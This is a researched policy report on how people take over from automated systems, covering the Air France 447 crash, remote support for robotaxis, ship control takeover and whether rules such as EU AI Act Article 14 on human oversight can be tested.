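The Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet, at night and in cloud. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air.

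| Seconds after the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | Autopilot and then automatic thrust disconnect; one co-pilot takes over and pulls the nose up |
| 11 | The other co-pilot says that they have lost the speeds |
| 31 | The left-hand speed display becomes valid again |
| 46 | A continuous stall warning begins; the pilot flying applies full thrust and keeps pulling up |
| 97 | The captain returns |
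| 263 | The recording ends as the aircraft hits the sea |

The co-pilot announced almost at once that he had the controls, so he did well by the usual measure of takeover time. But his inputs raised the nose to 11 degrees within about ten seconds. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. It fell at around 10,000 feet per minute, and all 228 people on board died.

The flight control computers had detected the sudden drop in measured airspeed, but no message identified it as the cause of the other failures. The crew saw only the consequences, and several signals conflicted:

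- The display gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which could suggest that the main danger was flying too fast.
- An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds and may have masked other sounds.
- Guidance bars on the pilots' displays disappeared and came back, at times directing the nose up while the stall warning sounded.
- The stall warning stopped when the measured speed fell too low to be valid. It came back when the pilot lowered the nose, so the correct action seemed to make things worse.

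The loss of valid speeds had also switched the flight controls from "normal law", in which the software prevents a stall, to "alternate law", in which it did not. The pilot flying may not have fully realised this, and BEA suggests that he may have shared a common belief that the aircraft could not stall. Firm limits are therefore especially dangerous if the failure that forces the pilot to take over also removes them.

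The co-pilots also lost track of who was flying. Neither could easily see what the other was doing with his sidestick. After about a minute and a half, the pilot in the left seat took priority over the controls. The other took it back almost immediately without saying so.

Training had done little to prepare them. Both had practised an airspeed failure in the simulator a few months earlier, but without the stream of messages they faced that night. They had practised stalls only at low altitude, where an aircraft has a much wider margin.

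Pilot error is part of the explanation. BEA could readily understand the first pull on the stick as a startled reaction, but not why the pilot kept pulling. In earlier airspeed failures on similar aircraft, crews had stayed close to their flight path. Yet almost all the crews who heard a stall warning then found it surprising and irrelevant, and none used the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed. The manufacturer, the airline and the authorities had relied on a procedure that crews did not follow.

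In May 2026 a Paris appeals court convicted Airbus and Air France of corporate manslaughter. According to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026), the court fined each company the maximum €225,000, and both said they would appeal. Airways' *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash* reports that the court thought the companies should have dealt with probe icing and inadequate pilot training sooner.

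### Alternatives to an abrupt handover

A system that reaches its limits can hold a simpler mode for a while instead of giving up all control at once. This might have been feasible on flight 447, where the left-hand speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds. In alternate law the A330 stays nearly level without any input on the stick, and BEA found that the turbulence called for only moderate corrections in roll. Software could perhaps have kept the wings level and the nose at its cruising angle while the crew worked out what had failed, since neither task needs an airspeed reading.

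Freezing the controls would not have been enough. The crew had just chosen a slower speed, so the engines had throttled back, and the disconnection locked them at 84% of their rated fan speed, while level flight required 95%. Without pilot input, the aircraft would gradually have slowed and could eventually have stalled. Engineers have to design a degraded mode to be safe and test it under likely sensor failures.

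A system may also have to reach a minimal risk condition without help. NASA's *HR-39* requires a crewed spacecraft's critical functions to keep working if the crew loses contact with Earth. The guidance extends this to an absent or incapacitated crew, in which case the spacecraft must reach a safe state on its own. A car can usually do this by stopping, but a spacecraft or an airliner has to keep going, which makes the safe state harder to define and more expensive to build.

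Gradual transfer is useful when a person is ready to take over but might do it badly. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports flight tests of software that blends its own commands with a pilot's on the VISTA, a modified F-16. In simplified form:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's input + λ × software's input

At λ = 0 the pilot has full control, and at λ = 1 the software does. If a pilot near an altitude ceiling commands 3 g, the software commands 1 g, and λ is 0.75, the aircraft pulls 1.5 g.

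In one test, the pilot deliberately tried to fly through a ceiling and then a floor. The software was meant to keep the aircraft within both limits, change the controls smoothly, restrict movement only towards a limit and always leave the pilot some authority. The aircraft stayed within the limits. When the pilot turned back from the ceiling, λ quickly fell to zero, so the pilot could move away freely.

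### Taking control back from a driver

One of the October 2026 proposals by Canada, ETSC and others would do something similar in automated cars. As GlobalAutoRegs summarises it, the car would keep safe control until the handover was complete. It would reduce its control gradually as the user took over, and could increase it again if the reduction made the car respond unsafely. A companion paper would let the car retake full control if the user was not controlling it safely.

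The case for this is strong during the handover. Drivers coming out of automation tend to brake and swerve too hard, and they do not regain steady control until long after their first input. If the car's sensors and steering are working, it makes little sense for the car to give up all control because the driver has touched the wheel. The VISTA test is only weak evidence for cars, though, because its pilot was deliberately flying towards known limits.

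The driver may also have noticed something the car has not detected. If a child runs out from between parked vans, a driver might steer across a lane marking, and software that treats leaving the lane as unsafe might steer back. Such cases may be rare on motorways, but they are one reason to have an override. The right to override the automation matters most when it is wrong, as it was on the 737 MAX, because its assessment of the person at the controls is then least reliable.

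Regulation 157 already allows a car to reduce or suppress a driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. This power is narrower than the one in the new proposal, where "unsafe" could cover much more, including imprecise steering that harms nobody. It is also easier to defend, because it resembles the last-instant rule of Auto GCAS.

The sponsors also want to clarify that a car must respond to a user's request to switch the automation off, though the response could be a refusal. Under another of their proposals, a car that does not need a fallback user would start a handover only if it determined that the user was available to drive. It could therefore refuse to hand control to a passenger who had fallen ill or was sitting in the wrong seat.

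Rules could reduce the conflict by treating a request to stop differently from a request to drive. A car can honour almost any request to stop because it can choose a safe way to do so, much as a category 1 stop lets a robot finish braking along its path. The person making the request does not have to check what is behind the car. Steering or accelerating requires a capable driver, so the case for making those requests conditional is stronger. This distinction would not help the driver who swerves for the child. That driver's steering should count unless the car has good evidence that the swerve will cause a collision.

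The car would also have to show continuously whether the driver, the car or both are steering, since both steer for part of a blended handover. Otherwise, a driver who feels the wheel resist might mistake the resistance for a fault and pull harder. The two co-pilots on flight 447 got into difficulty when control switched between them twice within moments.

The proposal would also need a measurable definition of an unsafe response, such as one predicted to end in a collision within a set time. Without one, a test laboratory could not tell whether a car that steered against its driver had complied with the rule.

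## What changes when the operator is remote or supervises many systems?

A remote operator sees less than someone on board, sees it slightly later, and may be busy with another vehicle when a problem arises. Remote help therefore works better for problems that can wait, such as a robotaxi stopped at a broken traffic light, than for emergencies that leave only seconds to act. Rules on remote operation mostly cover what remote operators may do and give much less detail on how quickly they must act.

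### Four kinds of remote support

In a paper for the UN drafting group's October 2026 meeting, the UK sorted the many terms for remote support into four categories, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The categories differ in who is driving, and therefore in how soon the remote person has to act. The last column of this table is inferred from the definitions and is not in the UK's paper.

| Type | What the remote person does | Who drives | What limits the time |
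|---|---|---|---|
| Remote driving | Performs the driving task | The remote person | The next hazard, perhaps seconds away |
| Remote assistance | Supplies information | The vehicle | How long the vehicle can safely wait for an answer |
| Remote fleet management | Observes the vehicles | The vehicle | How soon an unnoticed problem becomes dangerous |
| Remote termination | Disables automated driving until someone lifts the ban | A person on board, or nobody | How soon the same fault could hurt someone else |

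Suppose a car stops behind a parked van and sends a remote operator a request to cross the centre line. A 40-second wait for the answer delays the passengers but endangers nobody unless the car is blocking an ambulance. If a remote driver is steering the car round the van when a cyclist appears, 40 seconds is far too long. A clause requiring "remote support within 40 seconds" might be adequate for answering the car's request but would be useless for remote driving.

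Companies combine these jobs in different ways. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by US Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven developers of self-driving vehicles, found that Tesla's remote staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, says it does not rely on remote drivers. But one of its teams, based in the US, can move a stopped vehicle, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*.

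The boundary between driving and assisting is also unclear in law. *Remote Driving* (2023), which the law reform body for England and Wales, the Law Commission, wrote to advise the British government, covers people who control a vehicle on a public road over a wireless link. The Law Commission found little consensus on terms. It gives the example of automation that steers while a remote person watches the road and applies an emergency brake. That person does only part of the driving but must react as quickly as a driver. BSI (2023) excludes any "immediate safety critical interventions" from its definition of remote assistance, so a company could not call this job assistance under that definition.

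The UN rules that countries adopted in June 2026 do little to settle the matter. Their draft used the word "remote" 19 times but defined only remote termination, according to UNECE's *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A proposed note in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* explains that "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" were not meant to differ. Both refer to helping a car with decisions, such as when to overtake, while the car continues to do all the driving.

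### What distance adds

When a vehicle calls for help, a remote operator's response has more stages than that of a driver in the seat:

time required = wait for an operator + picture-building + decision + action + signal delay both ways + machine response

Picture-building is the time an operator needs to understand a scene they have not been watching. A driver who looks up from a film has felt the car brake or turn, but remote operators lack such cues. Johnsen and Aminoff (2024), in *Use of ANSI/HFES Human Readiness Level to Ensure Safety in Automation*, list vibration, sound and smell among the cues that offshore and ship crews use and a screen may not convey. They also warn that future remote crews may never have worked offshore, and so may not know what is missing.

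Cameras also limit what a remote operator can see. If a car stops because a passenger opens the rear door, an operator who sees only the road ahead may not know why.

Signal delay is the easiest stage to measure, and most of the companies gave Markey's office some figures for it:

| Company | Delay one way, in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140; 500 at worst |
| Waymo, US staff | 150 |
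| Nuro | 200 |
| Waymo, overseas staff | 250 |
| Motional | 300 from the vehicle, 80 to it |
| Zoox | 333 at worst |
| Aurora, Tesla | Neither an average nor a worst case |

At 50 km/h, a car travels 3.5 metres in 250 milliseconds. The Senate report cites research by Neumeier and colleagues suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and says nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. Tesla's silence about its delays therefore matters most, because its staff can drive the cars remotely.

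The report also treats delays in remote assistance as a serious danger, arguing that every millisecond counts in an emergency, but this is less convincing. An extra tenth of a second matters little when a car is standing still and waiting for an answer, because the remote assistant takes much longer than that to read the question. If the car is moving towards a hazard, the assistant would not have enough time to study the scene even with a perfect connection, so the car has to deal with the hazard itself.

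A lost connection is a more serious problem than a slow one. Several companies said their cars are often designed to reach a minimal risk condition, typically at the side of the road, if they cannot communicate with an operator in time. The Senate report points out that this assumes the car can pull over without help, although it may have requested help because its software could not determine how to proceed.

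A low speed limit makes a lost connection much less dangerous in remote driving. Suppose a car takes half a second to detect that the link has failed, and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared. It stops within 5 metres from 10 mph, but needs 31 metres from 50 km/h (31 mph), with nobody steering it around obstacles.

### How many vehicles can one operator handle?

Robotics researchers estimate the number with a measure called fan-out:

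number of systems = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a system can run acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with it. Dividing neglect time by interaction time and adding one gives an estimate of how many systems one operator can supervise. If each car runs for 30 minutes between calls and a call takes 1 minute, the estimate is 31 cars, with 30 running unattended while the operator helps one.

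This works only if calls never overlap. Real calls do, so some cars have to wait. If the 31 cars call at random, queueing theory predicts an average wait of about 4 minutes, even though the operator is idle 11% of the time. The formula gives an upper limit on the work one person could do, which is a poor guide to how many vehicles they can keep safe.

A smaller fleet has the same problem. Suppose 15 vehicles each call once every 30 minutes and a call takes 60 seconds on average. That makes 30 calls an hour, so one operator is busy half the time, which sounds comfortable. If calls arrive at random and their lengths follow an exponential distribution (many short calls and a few long ones), the share that wait longer than *t* seconds is

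share waiting = ρ × e^(−(1 − ρ) × t ÷ s)

where ρ is the fraction of time the operator is busy and s is the average length of a call in seconds. For a wait of 10 seconds this gives 0.5 × e^(−0.083), or 46%. Half of all calls arrive while the operator is helping someone else, and few of those operators finish within 10 seconds.

Sherry and Bashatah would allow operators to be late 0.1% of the time. If operators had to begin answering these vehicles' calls within 10 seconds, a lone operator could stay within that 0.1% only by spending about one minute in every 14 hours on calls, so sharing an operator among vehicles would have little advantage over giving each vehicle its own.

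Sharing calls among a group helps a great deal. Every row below has 15 vehicles per operator:

| Arrangement | Operators busy | Calls waiting over 10 s | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 vehicles, 1 operator | 50% | 46% | 60 s |
| The same, with calls 20 s longer | 67% | 64% | 160 s |
| 30 vehicles, 2 operators | 50% | 28% | 20 s |
| 150 vehicles, 10 operators | 50% | 1.6% | 0.4 s |

The second row shows that if agents take 20 seconds longer per call to build a picture of the situation, the average wait grows by 100 seconds, because each delay also holds up the vehicles behind it. Sharing calls among agents can add to this time, since the agent who picks up a call may never have seen that vehicle before.

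These figures assume that vehicles call independently. If a power cut made all 150 vehicles call at once, the ten operators would take about 14 minutes on average to reach the last one. A staffing level that almost never causes a wait on a normal day could therefore fail when many vehicles need help at the same time.

The queue also contains only vehicles that have detected a problem and requested help. An operator who must spot unreported failures across 15 vehicles, and divides their attention equally, can watch each for 4 seconds a minute. They will not see a hazard that develops in the other 56 seconds. One operator could therefore plausibly answer calls from several vehicles, but not provide the continuous monitoring that Level 2 automation requires.

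### What robotaxi companies disclose

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per agent, though some vehicles would have been off the road. Waymo says its agents answer specific requests rather than continuously monitor vehicles, and that the car can use or reject their advice. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the fleet had grown to 4,488 by the end of November, so the February ratio may no longer hold.

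Markey's office asked all seven companies how often remote staff help their vehicles, and all refused to say. Without that number, or the length of a typical call, outsiders cannot tell whether 70 agents is more than enough or too few. The signal delays do not help either, because they exclude the time a car waits for an agent to answer.

Waymo's own figures put an upper limit on the human attention available per ride. Seventy agents working around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, and the cars gave over 400,000 rides a week. Even if the agents were never idle, that is an average of less than 2 minutes per ride, too little for them to be driving the cars remotely for most of the journey. We can infer little from this limit about how often the cars need help, since 2 minutes is long enough for ten quick answers.

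The clearest evidence of what happens when many vehicles call for help at once comes from a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, which affected up to 130,000 customers and darkened traffic lights at major intersections. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

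Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask an agent to confirm that this is the safest choice. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The resulting surge of requests created a backlog, and some delayed responses added to congestion. Waymo temporarily paused its service in the area, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. It has not said how many requests the cars made or how long they waited.

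Waymo had introduced these confirmations as a precaution when it began operating, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. Staff can easily handle the checks when a few cars call, but hundreds of calls can overwhelm them. Waymo's remedy is to tell the cars when there is a regional power cut, so that they cross dark intersections more decisively. This should reduce calls in the next power cut, but a flood or a faulty software update could cause a different kind of surge. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed that the UN rules require an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet.

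A remote operator can also answer promptly but incorrectly. On 12 January 2026, in Austin, Texas, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a prompt to an agent in Michigan asking whether the bus had active signals. The agent replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended, according to the NTSB. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

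All seven companies had assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. A car can ignore advice that contradicts its sensor data, but it requests help when its own assessment is uncertain, which is when it is least able to detect a bad answer. In Austin, the human's answer took the car out of a safe state.

The Senate report uses the case to ask whether the agent held a US driving licence. About half of Waymo's remote staff work overseas and need only a local licence. That is a reasonable concern, since school bus rules differ between countries. But this agent was in Michigan, so the incident is poor evidence against overseas staff in particular.

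### Takeover at sea

Ships usually give operators more time to take over than cars do, but operators also need more time. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) reports that Shyshova and colleagues (2024) ran the first experiments on highly automated inland vessels and concluded that designers should expect takeover times of more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. A vessel moving at 15 km/h covers 83 metres in 20 seconds, which may be a long way in a narrow river.

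In a controlled study of remote supervision, Veitch and colleagues (2024) found that operators performed worse when they supervised three vessels than when they supervised one. Takeover outcomes were also materially worse when operators had 20 seconds to respond instead of 60, and a lack of decision support worsened performance too. Operators in a busy control centre are likely to face multiple vessels and short response times together.

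Most control centres today have one operator per vessel. Christensen and colleagues know of no published demonstration that one operator can supervise several vessels robustly in realistic conditions, although the business case for remote shipping often depends on one operator doing this.

Some designs keep a smaller crew on board and call them when needed. To estimate how long that would take, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, surveyed 47 master mariners about being called to the bridge by a junior officer. From the captain's point of view, the ship has been running by itself until the call comes. These are the average answers, in minutes:

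| Situation | Time to reach the bridge and understand the situation | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Most recent emergency call | 3.2 | 10.3 |
| Most stressful call | 3.1 | 8.1 |

On average, the captains had more than twice the time they needed. But the slowest said they needed up to 10 minutes in an emergency, longer than the average time available in the most stressful cases. Nine of the 47 said they needed 5 minutes, in which a container ship at 18 knots travels 1.5 nautical miles (2.8 km). More experienced captains were no quicker.

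The survey relies on captains' memories, and the sample is small. Its times include the walk to the bridge, so they would overstate the time needed by an operator at a desk in a remote control centre. Captains whose takeover ended in a disaster may also be less likely to fill in a questionnaire.

Its findings on handover quality are probably more useful for design. In the most stressful cases, 27 of 37 captains rated the junior officer's handover as effective, but only 18 said the same of the bridge alarms, and 11 called them ineffective. A remote operator taking over from software would have only the alarms and displays, with no officer to explain, for example, that a nearby fishing boat has been behaving oddly for ten minutes. An alarm may indicate only that the boat is close.

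Christensen and colleagues tried to make an autonomous boat safer while it waits for its operator to respond. Until the operator takes over with a joystick, an AI model interprets camera images and either picks one cautious manoeuvre from a set of options that keep the boat in navigable water or has the boat hold its position. The system is meant for hazards that must be interpreted, such as a flag that warns of divers below. On 40 harbour scenes, models that answered in under 10 seconds interpreted the scenes nearly as well as slower ones. The system also kept the boat farther from fires. A harbour trial showed that the chain from alert to human override worked, but it used a single vessel, so it does not show that one operator could manage several.

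Preparation for human operators can lag well behind the technology. Johnsen and Aminoff assessed an autonomous ferry and its shore control room on a nine-level scale of readiness for human use. The ferry's technology had reached the demonstration stage, but the project only partly met the scale's first two levels, which cover basic facts about the operators and guidelines for their displays. The team had done much of the human factors work but had not documented it systematically.

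### What the rules require

The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, has been writing a code for autonomous ships. A 2024 draft, as Christensen and colleagues quote it, required navigation automation to be "capable of being overridden at all times" and to let a person take control immediately. A ship that left its operating limits had to enter a predefined fallback state and notify its crew and operator. The automation could not change the voyage plan without approval. The wording may have changed since.

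"Immediately" describes only the controls, which an inspector can test by moving a joystick. The operator may need more than 20 seconds to understand why it needs moving. The duty to enter a fallback state is therefore the more important safeguard, provided that the state stays safe for as long as a slow operator might take.

The EU does not allow remote takeover of fully automated vehicles. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), a "remote intervention operator" may change the vehicle's route, confirm a manoeuvre that it proposes while stationary, or ask it to stop safely, but must not drive it. After an emergency stop, the operator may also ask it to move to a better place at no more than 6 km/h. The automation does all the driving and must handle critical situations by itself.

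If the safety concept includes a remote operator, the regulation requires the vehicle to have cameras showing its interior and surroundings, a way for passengers to call the operator, and powered doors that the operator can open. The vehicle must also log each request to the operator and each input from them. But the performance requirements set no time limit for answering and no maximum number of vehicles per operator. A car that stops safely in a traffic lane could comply even if it waits there for several minutes.

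The European Commission's amendment, *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), added requirements for cars that park themselves at up to 30 km/h and left the definition of the remote operator unchanged. The new tests include overriding a moving car from outside. The test steps do not specify how quickly the car must respond, and the approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria.

France divides the work between an operator, who carries out remote interventions, and a supervisor, who checks that operators follow the procedures, according to DGITM's *Remote intervention* (2024), from the French transport ministry. Uber's experience in Tempe, where supervisors rarely reviewed recordings of the operators, suggests that the supervisor's role is worth having.

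Germany regulates remote assistance and remote driving separately. Its 2021 law on autonomous vehicles provides for a technical supervisor, who can approve a manoeuvre or deactivate the vehicle but does not drive it. A later ordinance has allowed remote driving on public roads since December 2025 as a five-year trial.

US rules for small drones allow a pilot to operate only one at a time unless the FAA grants a waiver. This limit is easy to check, but it applies equally to a pilot steering by hand and to one watching drones follow fixed routes, so anyone who wants to run a fleet has to make a case for a waiver.

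The US has no federal standard on remote assistance for cars. NHTSA listed "Remote Assistance and Operational Oversight" as a possible chapter when it invited comments on its voluntary guidance in July 2026. In March 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey asked the agency to investigate the industry's practices and announced that he was working on a bill that would set standards for signal delay, the location and qualifications of remote staff, and reporting (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). The reporting requirement would probably add the most, because regulators cannot set sensible staffing rules without knowing how often vehicles request help.

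Technical standards may fill some of the gaps. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2025) includes test procedures for remote support, but only for low-speed Level 4 vehicles on predefined routes. The ISO standard allows remote driving under very limited conditions, according to BSI's *Intelligent transport systems*. ISO's *Road Vehicles*, a draft on human capabilities and limitations, covers remote monitors and assistants but not remote drivers, whose limitations matter most. According to DIN's *Intelligent transport systems*, work began in January 2026 on a third document that would classify remote support functions and set their performance requirements.

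The UN group has not yet decided how much to regulate. According to UNECE, the group accepted a proposal that the guidance on its 2026 rules should not cover how to report cases where a car needed remote interaction to get through a situation. Two manufacturers could therefore count such events differently. The UK suggests agreeing on definitions first, then possibly adding requirements for how a vehicle must perform when the remote support it expects does not arrive. A laboratory could test this without volunteers by leaving a car's call unanswered and checking where the car is, and what it is blocking, ten minutes later.

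## Do general rules on human oversight of AI specify enough to be tested?

General rules on human oversight of AI do not yet specify enough to be tested. They list what a person must be able to do, but not how well or how quickly. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, for example, names five abilities that an overseer must have. A laboratory could measure all five, but it would have to set its own pass marks. European standards are late but should eventually fill part of this gap.

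Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps to run a power grid. The act leaves cars and aircraft largely to their own sector rules, so many systems under Article 14 have no steering wheel or similar control for a person to take over, and no obvious takeover time.

### Article 14, duty by duty

The European Commission's *Article 14* places the design duty on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The provider must supply a system whose overseers are "enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to do five things. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, chooses the overseers. *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026), a guide from the German engineering association VDE, explains that deployers must choose people with the competence, training and authority for the job, and must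 suspend use if risks or malfunctions arise.

"Enabled" is a weak basis for a test, because a provider could meet the clause with a system that an attentive person can oversee, even if the people who actually oversee it rarely look. In a hypothetical case, a hiring tool recommends which applicants to reject, and a recruiter reviews its recommendations.

**Understanding and monitoring.** The recruiter must understand the tool's capacities and limitations and be able to detect anomalies. A good test would make the tool start rejecting everyone with a foreign degree and count how many applicants it rejects before the recruiter notices. Article 14 does not say how many would be too many. A quiz on the manual would be a weaker test because it would measure only memory. In the test-track study of supervised driving, explicit instructions about the car's limits did not prevent crashes, so a good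 quiz score would be poor evidence that the recruiter will catch a fault.

The overseer must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output. A single training slide might satisfy the literal wording. But people can know about a bias and still have it, so a useful test would measure their decisions. Suppose recruiters wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants when working alone, but 40% when the tool wrongly recommends rejection. The bad advice accounts for the difference of 30 percentage points. The test works only if the testers know which applicants are qualified, and the right answer is much harder to establish in hiring than in a driving simulator.

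**Interpreting outputs** is probably the easiest duty to test. If a hiring tool gives an applicant a score of 72, a recruiter may read it as a 72% chance of doing the job well, when it means the applicant ranks above 72% of the others. Testers can ask a sample of recruiters what the number means and what they would do next.

The overseer must be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who disputes an AI diagnosis. The system must let the doctor change the result, and the changed result must take effect. In hiring, a tester could reinstate a rejected applicant and check whether the interview invitation goes out.

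A working override does not guarantee better decisions. Suppose the tool is wrong in 20 of 1,000 cases. The recruiter catches 60% of those errors but also wrongly overrules 5% of the 980 correct recommendations. That leaves 8 uncaught errors and adds 49 new ones, so oversight has raised the total from 20 to 57. Oversight reduces the number of errors only if

share of errors caught × error rate > share of correct outputs overruled × (1 − error rate)

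With these figures, the recruiter would have to overrule no more than about 1.2% of correct recommendations. This limit treats all errors as equally bad. If wrongly rejecting someone is much worse than wrongly interviewing them, a recruiter who reinstates too many people may still do more good than harm. A test that measured only how many of the tool's errors people catch would not count the correct recommendations they overrule.

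**Stopping.** The overseer must be able to interrupt the system through a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it "in a safe state". This resembles the rules on emergency stops for machines, and a tester can measure how long the system takes to halt after the button is pressed. But someone must first define the safe state. If the hiring tool halts after emailing 400 of 1,000 applicants, halting does not retract any mistaken rejections already sent. A safer design might hold all the emails until the batch is complete and someone has reviewed it.

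Article 14 does contain one number, which applies to certain systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. An auditor can count two confirmations, but their value depends on how independent they are. If each reviewer would wrongly confirm 10% of false matches, two independent reviewers would both confirm only 1% of them, but the figure would stay at 10% if the second simply agreed with the first.

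### Late duties and later standards

None of these duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in its Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The rules for high-risk uses listed in the act itself, including hiring, will now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for high-risk AI built into regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026. The omnibus did not change the five duties themselves.

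A lack of standards was one reason for the delay. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the part of the law the standard covers, once the EU has published a reference to the standard in its Official Journal. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had completed one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the one on human oversight.

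The standards may never set a pass mark for human oversight, partly because of the European Commission's instructions to the standards bodies. The *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) calls for test methods and "objectively verifiable criteria" in all the standards, but only "where applicable". It requires the standards bodies to make providers choose, declare and reliably measure their accuracy metrics, but for human oversight it requires only specifications that cover all of Article 14. The request also refers to specific instructions on tailoring the oversight standard to particular sectors, but the section it cites contains none.

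The draft oversight standard, prEN 18229-3, is more promising than the request. The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of the draft, includes clauses on the reaction timeframe, overload, testing for automation bias, and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. It separates continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert and review after the fact, which place different demands on a person. It also lists separate functional requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output and for moving to a safe state. Another clause limits the residual risk where oversight depends on measures the deployer must carry out.

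These are largely the right subjects, given the evidence from cars and aircraft. But DIN says the standard is not specific to any sector, so it could hardly set one reaction time for both a hiring tool and a power grid. The most it can reasonably do is require each provider to work out a limit for each risk and show that overseers meet it, as the late-completion method does for vehicles. If the reaction-timeframe clause only requires providers to write down a number, it could repeat the history of the three-second rule for pilots.

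DIN published the draft oversight standard in August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. CEN and CENELEC (2025) have decided to let some delayed AI standards skip the final formal vote after a positive first ballot, leaving remaining comments for the next version, a measure they call exceptional and temporary. It isn't clear that the decision covers the oversight draft, which was then still part of a combined standard on logging, transparency and oversight. Skipping the vote saves months, but a vague clause that survives the first ballot may stay in force until the revision.

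In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in how standards bodies develop EU standards for AI, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). This matters for testability because outsiders need to see who argued against a pass mark to understand why a standard lacks one.

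### What the international standards add

International standards describe the handover itself more carefully than Article 14 does. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2024), better known as TS 8200, is a technical specification on the controllability of automated AI systems. It covers four subjects:

- whether an outside controller can observe what state the system is in, and how the system moves between states
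- the process of transferring control, and what the transfer costs
- how to react to uncertainty during a transfer
- how to verify and validate all this.

The cruise control described earlier might have the states "off", "holding speed", "following a car" and "failed". A tester could put it in each state and check whether the driver can tell which it is, then press the brake and check which state follows. The clause "the operator can override" gives a tester far less to check. For the 737 MAX or flight 447, reviewers with a list of states might have seen that switching off one function also took away another that the pilots needed.

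It is also useful to consider the drawbacks of transferring control. One is the delay, during which the system may have to keep running safely. A hiring tool can sit idle while a recruiter reads the files, so little is lost beyond the recruiter's afternoon. For a system that balances a power grid, the same delay could cause a blackout.

TS 8200 is a framework, so it does not specify how long a transfer may take. ISO and IEC are also writing *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), numbered 42105, which extends TS 8200 to human control and monitoring. The draft went to ballot in November 2025 and was still in development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a list from Luxembourg's standards authorities. Because 42105 gives guidance rather than requirements, an organisation could not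 fail to comply with it.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The US military's rule is vaguer in its main clause but in some ways easier to test. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". The phrase also does not require that a person be able to intervene after launch, because a commander may already have exercised judgment when deciding where and when to use the weapon.

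Campaigners prefer the term "meaningful human control", which the organisation Article 36 introduced in 2013 and which became central to UN talks on autonomous weapons in 2014. The US objects that the term is subjective and ambiguous, and Liu and Xu accept that it still has no universally agreed definition. The objection is fair, but it also applies to "appropriate levels of human judgment". Neither phrase specifies anything that two inspectors could measure to settle a disagreement about a weapon.

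The directive's other clauses are much more concrete. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, or stop or seek further input from an operator. Testers can check that on a range. The directive also requires realistic testing, and senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. So a rule can leave its central phrase undefined and still constrain a design if it also sets measurable limits and assigns a decision-maker. Article 14 lists more human abilities but sets no equivalent limit on where and for how long a system may act.

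### Ben Green's objection

In "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022), the legal scholar and algorithms researcher Ben Green surveyed 41 policies. He argued that people are unable to perform the oversight these policies assign to them, and that the policies legitimise the use of faulty algorithms anyway. Better wording would not resolve these objections.

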